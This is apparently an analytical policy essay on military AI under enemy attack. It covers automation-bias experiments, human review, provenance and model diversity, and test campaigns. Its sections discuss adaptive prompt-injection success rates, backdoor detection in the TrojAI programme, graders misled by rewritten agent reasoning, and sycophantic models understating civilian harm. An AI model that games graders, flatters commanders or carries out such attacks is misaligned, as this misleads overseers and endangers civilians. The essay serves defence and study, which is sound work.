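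The same paper reports a test of 236 West Point cadets. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds each, and judged from the wings and tail whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the five easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 young people with some university education in nine countries. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the other group, after adjusting for differences between the two.

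Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about as often as the public, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This probably overstates aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of those rounds included AI advice, which makes about 520 trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

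The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether it was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the greater trust in tested advisers as sensible, and in ordinary use it would be. But in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description did not indicate which. An enemy who corrupts a well-tested system would likewise benefit from its good reputation. In earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people also made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

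Cadets aren't typical soldiers either. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The amount of training may matter. The public data came from an experiment on 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used it to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it, and found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. A one-hour introduction to AI might therefore do more harm than good.

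A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found no automation bias. It used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when many civilians might die, but more detailed information removed the difference (Shereshevsky 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. A lower approval rate also isn't necessarily a mistake, because some recommendations should be rejected.

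The finding is hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. The paper mentions reports that operators approved suggestions from the Israeli system Lavender in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Kahn and colleagues think that the early accounts of these quick reviews were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If the accounts were right, people may behave differently in an experiment than after weeks of approving targets in a war.

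In an Australian experiment, trainee officers largely ignored the AI. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 54 trainees films of a person who might be a threat and asked whether they would shoot. Labels on the screen, like those from image-recognition software, were right, wrong or absent. The labels had no significant effect, either on these trainees or on 27 others who watched blurred versions of the films. In one set of clear films, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a person in uniform held a rifle but 32 per cent when the person held an oddly shaped camera. Replacing a wrong label with a correct one might have prevented mistakes, but it made no measurable difference.

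How much officers say they trust AI is a weaker guide to what they would do. In October 2023, senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in hypothetical AI systems (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Trust was also higher when people kept some control and when international rules applied.

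None of these studies set out to measure how trust changes after staff discover that an enemy has deceived the system. The loss of trust could do more damage than the deception. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 of every 100 assessments and the staff, working without it, are wrong in 20. If the staff abandon the software after one deception, they will make 15 extra errors in every 100 assessments from then on. An enemy might therefore want the staff to discover the deception. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* describes such attacks, which undermine confidence in information without destroying equipment.

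Giving up the software would sometimes be right. If the enemy has corrupted a share q of the answers that would otherwise be correct, the software's error rate is 0.05 + 0.95q, which exceeds the staff's error rate of 20 per cent once q is above about 16 per cent. After a single deception, the true share is probably far lower. But the enemy will have chosen which answers to corrupt, and may have chosen the most important ones. A reasonable response would be to keep using the software for routine work while checking its most important recommendations separately, at least until engineers have found the cause.

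### Chinese views of dependence

Chinese military writers worry about the same problems, partly because the PLA has little recent experience of war. The American research institute FPRI (2025) argues that China uses AI war games, predictive models and algorithmic planning as a substitute for that experience. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), adds that simulations could both train commanders and produce training data for a future "command brain". If they did both, officers and software could learn the same wrong lesson from a mistake in the simulation, and the officers would be less likely to notice when the software repeated it.

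*PLA Daily* said on New Year's Eve 2024 that the PLA preferred to keep people in charge, under a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", DT Next reported. That division of labour is hard to maintain if AI also helps with the planning. The newspaper has since called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat", according to the South China Morning Post. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly worry that American systems might understate civilian harm when a higher figure would get in the way of the mission.

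Sycophancy would make false reports more effective. If a commander expects an attack from the north and asks the software for signs of one, a sycophantic model may give too much weight to a river crossing that the enemy has staged. An article from the Royal Australian Air Force argues that politics makes the problem worse in China. Purges have removed many experienced leaders, which increases the PLA's reliance on AI, while political pressure distorts its data.

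*PLA Daily* recommended war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice. These would address automation bias but could also teach officers to overrule good advice. A fair test would mix sound and corrupted recommendations without telling the officers which were which, and would count how often they accepted corrupted advice and how often they rejected sound advice.

### What a human reviewer can check

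Armed forces usually respond to these risks by promising that a person will make the final decision. The protection this gives depends on which claims the person can check. The table gives rough judgements for a typical air strike.

| Claim behind the recommendation | What an officer could check it against | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The object is a missile launcher | The original video, then another type of sensor | Seconds to minutes |
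| The launcher is still there | A new image from a drone or satellite | Minutes to hours |
| The building contains no civilians | Long observation, local sources, recent records from outside the targeting database | Hours to days |
| The enemy is preparing to attack | Other intelligence, which may rest on the same reports | Hours to days, often with no firm answer |
| This strike is the best use of the aircraft | Nothing conclusive, even afterwards | No fixed time |

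The experiments with cadets and trainees tested the first row, since participants could see the aircraft or the person. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their main analysis because an obscured feature made it impossible to check the advice by eye. The experiments' results are therefore encouraging about wrong labels but provide little evidence about corrupted advice, most of which would fall in the lower rows.

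The pace of targeting also limits how much people can check. At the Iran campaign's rate of about 340 targets a day, reviewing each for 30 minutes would take 170 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, which is the 18th Airborne Corps' entire targeting cell. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 340 in under two hours, but could do little more than read the screen. A force can do the longer review if it counts the reviewers as part of the software's cost, which would use up some of the savings in staff.

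More time to check doesn't help if every source has the same error. Ten officers who checked the Minab school against the outdated US map would all have found a military site. A recent satellite image or a local business directory might have shown that it was a school.

Explanations have the same weakness. According to the reader's comments on Schneier's post, participants in the second Israeli experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike, which made them more willing to rely on the software. That is good if the sources are sound. In the depot example, the three pieces might be the post, the news article and the liaison officer's message, and the officer viewing them would feel better informed while still relying on one false story. The display would have to show where each report originally came from.

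A second AI system isn't necessarily an independent source either. In a fictional scene in Issues in Science and Technology, two Ukrainian programs recommend different targets from the same stream of data, and the commander has minutes to choose. The disagreement at least warns the commander that something is uncertain. The commander would have had no such warning if both programs had processed the same false report and agreed.

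The Modern War Institute argues that overriding a system at the last moment is the least reliable way to catch its errors, because time is short and information is incomplete. People can do more before the list appears, by deciding in peacetime which kinds of report are enough on their own to justify a strike and by requiring at least one source that the enemy could not easily have written or staged. For the depot, that might mean a drone flight to look for tracks and guards. If the flight takes 20 minutes, a real launcher may escape. A force might accept that risk near homes and schools but skip the check for a warship at sea.

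Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that uses such software and to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. That person would have a reason to ask where a report came from, but the rule would be unfair if they had no time or means to find out.

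Even a sound review may be too narrow. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. The law of armed conflict permits a force to attack lawful targets but doesn't require it to attack them all, and armies have often held back, in part because they lacked the capacity to do more. A reviewer with 50 targets a day will probably check whether each strike is lawful but have little time to consider whether it is worth making.

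## Building and testing AI for a network under attack

A human reviewer can't make up for every weakness in the system. A model that resists poisoning will still give bad advice if its map data is false, and even good advice is useless if it can't reach the drone. Engineers therefore have to protect the whole kill chain, and each defence makes the system slower, more expensive or less accurate.

### Protecting the whole chain

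A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, when it arrived and what has changed it since. In the depot example, such records would have shown that all four documents came from one online post, so the software could have counted the story once. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, argues that lasting defences tend to use information an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where data came from and whether different models disagree. Provenance records also speed up repairs, because staff who discover a false report can look up every recommendation that relied on it.

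Storing the records is cheap, since at two kilobytes a page, records for the six million pages that Maven takes in each day would fill about 12 gigabytes. Adapting old software to write the records is much more expensive. Intelligence agencies may also refuse to name their sources to everyone on the network, though giving each secret source a code number would still show when two reports came from the same source. Even a perfect record of where a report came from doesn't show whether the original report was true.

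Using models from different suppliers for the same task limits how much of a force one fault can affect. Suppose each model has a 2 per cent chance of hiding a serious fault. If 100 drones all run one model, the chance of losing all 100 is 2 per cent. If half of them run a second model whose faults are independent, the chance of losing at least 50 rises to about 4 per cent, but the chance of losing all 100 falls to 0.04 per cent. Real models share many faults, so the benefit would be smaller. The force also has to buy, test and update two models, and the second is probably less accurate. If one model labels 95 per cent of objects correctly and the other 92 per cent, an evenly split fleet averages 93.5 per cent.

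According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026. Having more suppliers protects against common-mode failure only if several do the same job, or if staff can quickly replace one with another.

Independent confirmation requires a sensor and a link that the same attack wouldn't reach. For example, a scout with a telephone could check video sent by satellite. The main drawback is the time this takes. A 20-minute drone flight for each of the Iran campaign's 340 daily targets would add up to about 113 flying hours a day.

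Monitoring in the field helps staff notice silent failures sooner. If staff check *c* outputs an hour against an independent source, and an enemy has corrupted a fraction *f* of all outputs, they will find the first corrupted one after 1/(*cf*) hours on average. With ten checks an hour and 2 per cent of outputs corrupted, that is five hours. If the enemy corrupts only one output in a thousand, it is 100 hours, and staff would need to make 200 checks an hour to reduce it to five hours.

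Software can do some of the work of checking whether a system has changed since testers approved it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) discusses keeping a frozen copy of the approved version and periodically giving it a sample of the live inputs. If its answers start to differ from those of the system in use, something has changed. Running the copy takes extra computing power, and the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was in the model from the start, because both versions would have it.

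A fallback mode narrows what a system may do as its links fail or its confidence drops. If a drone loses its link after an officer has approved an attack, it might be allowed to finish the attack only within five minutes and within 500 metres of the approved point. If its sensors also give conflicting readings, it would have to fly home. At headquarters, software that can't trace a report's origin might show the report on the map but not use it to rank targets.

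Such limits are much stronger if a separate program enforces them. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a system in which the model could propose actions but had no power to authorise them. Attackers who adapted to its text filter sometimes changed the task or the format of an answer, for example to a haiku. None of them could make the system authorise an action, even with full knowledge of how it worked. This approach works for rules that engineers can write precisely, such as a boundary on a map. "Don't hit civilians" is much harder to turn into a rule that a program can check.

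Strict checks also block legitimate work. *CausalArmor* (2026) measured this on a civilian agent that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One filter cut the share of successful attacks from 89 per cent to 6, but the share of normal tasks the agent completed fell from 74 per cent to 55. With the paper's own method, 4 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 71 per cent of normal tasks, but it took 1.38 times as long. An enemy can also exploit a cautious fallback mode. If jamming reliably sends drones home, a jammer can protect a launcher without shooting anything down.

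### Why ordinary test scores mislead

Suppose a model correctly labels 99 per cent of launchers in normal conditions but only 10 per cent of those under a certain kind of netting. If that netting covers one launcher in 100 in the test pictures, the model scores about 98 per cent on the test. Once the enemy buys enough netting for every launcher, the model will label only 10 per cent of them correctly.

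A clean test record can mislead in the same way. If 300 random cases produce no failures, there is 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent (3/300). This holds only if the cases in the war resemble those in the test, and an opponent who chooses the inputs can make sure they don't.

Many published tests of defences against prompt injection use a fixed list of attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that this overstates security, because a resourceful attacker who knows the defence will adjust the attack until it works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones on a small language model with various defences. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the most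 successful adaptive one worked 41.8 per cent of the time. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

Some defences that stop most fixed attacks fail against attackers who adapt. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers compromised one defended web agent 15.9 per cent of the time with fixed attacks and 80.6 per cent of the time after adapting. *Beyond Pattern Matching* adds that a detector that does 10 per cent better on a fixed test is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. A buyer who chooses between two defences by their scores on fixed tests may therefore pay for an advantage that disappears against adaptive attackers.

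These were civilian agents, whose attackers usually get more attempts and feedback than a wartime enemy would. Adaptive tests may therefore overstate the danger to a military system, but fixed tests are still a worse guide because they don't include an enemy that learns.

### What a test campaign would measure

A better test campaign would use a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and give it whatever a capable enemy might have, such as a copy of the model and a few weeks to study it. The testers would measure how performance changes as links fail, how long staff take to notice corruption, what share of units it affects and how long recovery takes. They should also count the trials in which nobody noticed the corruption, because an average detection time would leave out these worst cases.

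The table shows an invented test report on two systems that each control 60 drones. System A runs one model on every drone. System B runs that model on half its drones and another supplier's model on the rest. It also records where data came from and has fallback modes. The red team had a copy of System A's model.

| Measure (all figures invented) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in an ordinary test | 96% | 95% |
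| Missions completed, all links working | 90% | 87% |
| Missions completed, half the links jammed | 52% | 70% |
| Missions completed, every link jammed | 8% | 35% |
| Median time to notice corrupted labels | 9 hours | 50 minutes |
| Trials in which nobody noticed within a day | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Drones affected by the worst attack | 60 | 34 |
| Time to restore normal performance | 30 hours | 6 hours |

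A buyer who looked only at the first two rows would choose A. If each drone labels 20 objects an hour, the fleet labels 28,800 a day, and B gets 288 more of them wrong than A does. But if the worst attack makes each affected drone send two extra wrong labels an hour until someone notices, the attack would add 1,080 wrong labels with A and about 57 with B in a typical trial. B would then make fewer errors overall if such an attack succeeded more often than about once every three and a half days.

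That comparison treats all errors as equal, but an enemy would try to cause the most harmful ones. It also uses the median detection time, which leaves out how much damage A would do in the three trials in which nobody noticed. A commander might reasonably choose B even if attacks were much rarer, and then ask why nobody noticed in one of B's trials.

### Testing agents that change as they work

AI agents are harder to test because they choose their own sources, remember earlier work and pass tasks to one another. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, promising "rigorous testing". The program will use agents to search the Pentagon's intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods could support such a promise. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and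 interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices depend on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

| What testers assume | Why it fails for agents |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Actions of the same type can have very different consequences |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its sources while it works |
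| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences grow |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory changes its behaviour under the same version number |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
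| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
| A person can supervise the system | It may be too fast and opaque for anyone to step in |

The first assumption fails in one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" and examines only the first would miss a potential disaster. There is also some experimental evidence against the seventh assumption. Richard and colleagues cite a test in which two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time.

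Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support a broad claim that such a system is reliable, but might support narrower ones. Testers could approve an agent for one defined job in stated conditions, judge the steps it took as well as its final answer, and have separate software block forbidden actions. They could also run the same case many times to see how much the answers normally vary, and plant known errors in the messages between agents to see how far those errors spread. Approval would expire after a set time, or when someone adds an agent or the system's behaviour changes. A named person would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

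This would be slow and expensive, and automation only partly helps. Language models can grade an agent's work, but one study the paper cites found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, could raise the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

The paper leaves a large gap by not assessing how to test human supervision, the safeguard armed forces promise most often. It also infers most of the failures it describes from how agents work, without testing any military system. Secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

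### What GARD and TrojAI found

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began an earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), to protect models against false inputs, such as a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA's *GARD* page says that existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and that the usual measures of robustness were often too simple to be relevant to security. GARD produced a toolbox for developers and a testbed, Armory, in which evaluators can repeat attacks. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, doubted that any one defence could stay perfect forever. GARD aimed to let developers install new defences quickly as new attacks appeared. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the programme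 was due to end in fiscal 2024 and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

A second programme, TrojAI, looked for backdoors in finished models. It ran from 2020 under IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis checks a model's internal values for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful but needs far more computing power.

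The detectors had some of the same weaknesses as the models they examined. Many fitted one test round too closely and did worse elsewhere. In one round, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean language models from those whose backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. The sample was small, and detectors in an earlier round lost little accuracy on such backdoors. But an attacker with many chances to use a trigger could accept a less reliable backdoor if it were harder to find. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, which is some evidence that diversity helps in defences as well as in models.

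TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses an enemy can exploit without poisoning anything. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognise them. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. An army that finds a backdoor would therefore be safer replacing the model, if it has another ready. The programme didn't cover AI agents or models with more than seven billion parameters, so its results offer little reassurance about the newest military systems.

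DARPA followed GARD with SABER, a 24-month programme to build a red team that attacks autonomous ground and air systems in realistic exercises. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the AI. The programme page says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems.

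### The Pentagon's choice of speed

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. It lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use of AI, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also requires the department to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

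The case for speed is partly about the enemy. Hegseth called barriers in testing and other areas "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). The war in Ukraine gives this view some support, because forces there have had to change their software within months or even days. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox", in which armed forces buy hardware over decades but need to update its software in days or hours.

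Slow approval also weakens security. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, writes that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. If engineers find a flaw in a model and the corrected version has to wait that long, the enemy can keep exploiting the flaw. Frequent updates also make it harder for an attacker to prepare against a particular version. The modular designs that the strategy requires let staff replace one component without rebuilding the rest, which should help with both recovery and diversity.

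Kane and Chaudhry argue that evaluation should come first. They accept that many of the old barriers had to go, but say the board can't fix a shortage of testers by granting waivers. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In the latest public test figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software may have improved a great deal since then, but no newer figures are public. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the staff cuts and missing figures would matter to supporters of the strategy too.

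The Pentagon has too few testers of its own, so it relies on suppliers to assess their own products. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, objects that the strategy makes oversight a negotiable exception instead of a baseline. An office with a 30-day deadline has an obvious reason to ask for a waiver, while the benefit of a skipped test may not become clear until a war.

Congress has written some requirements into law, which puts them outside the board's authority. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a team to set testing standards, protected environments for experiments, and a security policy that covers threats such as prompt injection and tampering with models. By August, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had not established the team, the test environment or a new oversight committee, although the deadlines for all three had passed. It had also missed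 its own July deadline for demonstrating the strategy's main projects.

Speed and evaluation conflict less than the argument implies, because approval covers both whether software would endanger the network it runs on and whether it does its job. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up the network review with provisional approvals and continuous monitoring. To check that the software does its job, they want independent testers to compare it with human analysts and repeat adversarial tests on every new version. Courtney likewise proposes different levels of certification and adversarial security tests as part of operational testing.

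Fallback modes could help with the remaining delay. Within 30 days, a new model could start on work that people can easily check, such as searching documents, but it would rank targets only after a red team had attacked it. If a full red-team campaign takes four months and suppliers release a new model every three months, the model that ranks targets will always be at least one version behind. Using an older model loses some accuracy, but that model can take over if the new one fails.

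## Conventional deterrence and the incentive to strike first

How well military AI holds up under attack affects the incentives to start a war as well as the fighting itself. A rival that expects to disable American AI on the first day has more reason to start a war. If Washington fears such an attack, it has more reason to strike first.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this problem the capability/vulnerability paradox in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a report from the Center for a New American Security. Digital technology makes a force much more effective, but the more the force depends on it, the more an enemy gains by striking first. The weaker side is tempted to strike early because it can't win against an intact network. The stronger side is tempted to destroy the weapons that threaten its network while it still can, because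 it can't fight effectively without that network.

The danger comes from dependence more than from the technology itself. Losing a data link that supplies targets is a nuisance for a radar crew that can still find them with its own radar, but it may put the whole battery out of action if the crew can no longer work without the link. In 2016 Schneider thought that few if any states were fully dependent but that the United States was heading that way. Its F-35 fighter relied on a networked maintenance system, and a Navy team playing the enemy had broken into it without being noticed.

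The SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, illustrates the trade-off. Its advertised chance of destroying a target was 50 per cent with analogue equipment and 72 to 99 per cent after a digital upgrade. At 72 per cent, the upgraded missile would destroy more targets on average unless an enemy could disable it more than about 31 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5/0.72). But the average may not matter to an attacker who can disable it once, on a chosen day. In 2007 Israeli aircraft flew into Syria, and the country's fairly capable air defences did not react. Later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut them down.

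Schneider uses oil as a historical example. The combustion engine gave armed forces tanks, aircraft and better ships, but made them dependent on fuel. In 1941 an American oil embargo threatened to halt Japan's navy, which weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor while its ships could still sail. A state that feared losing its network might similarly attack while its AI still worked.

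The oil case fits the paradox only partly. Japan depended on imported oil, but it was also industrially much weaker than the United States. The embargo had already begun, so waiting meant a certain loss rather than a possible one. Japan could also have tried to end the embargo by withdrawing from China, which its leaders refused to do. The Syrian case may show an attacker exploiting a networked defence, but Israel was the stronger side and no war followed. Neither case shows how often dependence leads to war. Many countries have run their armed forces on imported oil without attacking anyone to secure it.

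Schneider narrowed the claim in a 2019 article. According to the summary in *Article Review 137* (Grauer, 2020), the article argues that crises are likely to be unstable when one or both sides rely on centralised information systems that an enemy can attack, and are likely to be steadier when both sides have more diffuse networks.

### When attacking looks better than waiting

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate the paradox. A government in a crisis can attack now or wait. Let P be the value it places on peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the enemy does. Let q be the chance that the enemy will attack if the government waits. Attacking gives F, while waiting gives (1 − q)P + qS on average, so attacking is better once

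q > (P − F)/(P − S)

If P is 0, F is −4 and S is −10, the threshold is 0.4, so the government would attack if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 40 per cent. If being struck first would be much worse, with S at −20, the threshold falls to 0.2. If the force could absorb the blow fairly well, with S at −5, the threshold rises to 0.8.

Suppose two rivals, Blue and Red, both start with a threshold of 0.4, and Blue then builds its force around AI. Fragile AI lowers Blue's S, because losing the AI would cripple Blue's force, and raises Red's F, because a first strike by Red would achieve more. Resilient AI has the opposite effects.

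| Blue's AI | Blue's S | Blue's threshold | Red's F | Red's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | −10 | 0.4 | −4 | 0.4 |
| Fragile | −20 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Resilient | −5 | 0.8 | −7 | 0.7 |

Fragile AI also gives each side reason to raise its estimate of q, because each knows that the other now needs less provocation to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose ideas Gavin (2026) reassesses in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, described how two governments that both prefer peace can frighten each other into war in this way. If Blue's AI is so fragile that Red's F rises above zero, deterrence has failed, because Red prefers attacking to peace even if it doesn't fear an attack.

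Resilient AI doesn't always reduce the incentive to strike first, because it can also make its owner better at attacking. Suppose Blue's AI is resilient (S at −5) but also good enough at finding targets to raise Blue's F from −4 to −1. Blue's threshold is then 0.2, the same as with fragile AI. Red may also find it hard to tell whether Blue's backup links are for surviving an attack or for fighting on after launching one. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions look like threats to the other. Nelson (2025) argues in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* that some uses of new technology can strengthen defences or ease this dilemma, especially if arms control limits the qualities of weapons rather than their numbers.

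### False alarms, hidden sabotage and closing windows

A war can also start because someone overestimates q. Suppose the chance of an enemy attack in a crisis is 5 per cent. An AI warning system detects 90 per cent of real preparations, but raises an alarm in 10 per cent of crises in which no attack is coming. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack after an alarm is 32 per cent. A government with a threshold of 0.4 would still wait, but one with fragile AI and a threshold of 0.2 would attack, and about two times in three the enemy would not have been planning to attack.

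More time would often prevent this mistake. If a second, independent system of the same quality found nothing, the chance of an attack would drop back to 5 per cent. But AI tends to shorten the time available. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that armed forces want AI partly to operate at "machine speed" and act before an opponent can decide what to do. Leaders under that pressure are more likely to rely on intuition than on careful reasoning. Speed may also make them cautious. In an earlier article that Grauer summarises, Horowitz argued that fast autonomous weapons could encourage a first strike, but that leaders might hold back because they doubted their own weapons or didn't know how the enemy's would respond.

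If engineers discover sabotage during a crisis, S and q can change together. Suppose they find a backdoor in one targeting model. Commanders can't be sure that the other models are clean, so their estimate of S might fall from −10 to −16, which lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.25. They may also see the backdoor as preparation for war and raise their estimate of q from 0.1 to 0.3. Together these changes make attacking look better, even though an intelligence service might have planted the backdoor years ago with no plan to use it.

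Ordinary spying can cause the same alarm. A hacker who wants to copy a model may need much the same access as one who wants to corrupt it, so the victim can't easily tell which one it has found. But according to an article on the security website Lawfare, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that constant contact between rival cyber forces can add to stability by clarifying which behaviour is acceptable. That is plausible for familiar kinds of espionage, but states have much less shared experience of probing each other's targeting software.

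Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give rivals a forum to share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. This could help after a drone strayed across a border, but neither side would be likely to use the forum to discuss its secret intrusions.

A government may also attack because it expects its position to get worse. In the model, this lowers P, the value of continued peace. If P falls from 0 to −2 while F and S stay at −4 and −10, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.25. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument of this kind by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could open a window for a disarming preventive strike.

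The window for cyberattacks may be shorter. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that AI will favour attackers at first, because many defenders are slow to adopt it. Maschmeyer expects it to favour defenders later, because AI is better at detecting intrusions than at the deception that the most advanced attacks need. In the Hugging Face hack of 2026, the intruding AI took 17,600 actions in four days, which made it easy to notice. Grauer reports that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used formal models and found a similar pattern, in which growing investment in cyber weapons helps attackers first and defenders later. An attacker who expected this shift might want to act soon.

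### Denying a quick win

Paralysing a network usually helps an attacker only if the paralysis lasts long enough for the attacker to achieve something else. Suppose an invasion fleet needs 24 hours to cross a strait and unload. In the invented test report on two drone systems, System A took 30 hours to recover and System B took six. Paralysing a force built on System A would give the fleet time to land. The same attack on a force built on System B would do damage, but the defenders would recover while the fleet was still at sea. Deterrence by denial therefore depends as much on recovery time as on preventing the attack.

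The shape of the network also affects how sure an attacker can be of success. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) draws on percolation theory, which studies how networks break apart as they lose nodes. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them can keep working after losing many nodes, while one with a few large hubs may collapse after losing one or two. Schneider writes about nuclear forces, but the reasoning also applies to conventional ones.

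Suppose paralysing Blue's network is worth +2 to Red, a failed attempt is worth −10, and Red's S is also −10. If Blue's whole force depends on one hub, and Red has a 70 per cent chance of disabling it, Red's F is −1.6 (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10) and its threshold is 0.16. If Blue instead has five hubs, any one of which can keep the force working, and the five attacks succeed or fail independently, Red has a 17 per cent chance of disabling them all. Its F falls to about −8 and its threshold rises to 0.8. But if all five hubs run a model with the same backdoor, one attack could disable them together, and Red's threshold would again be 0.16.

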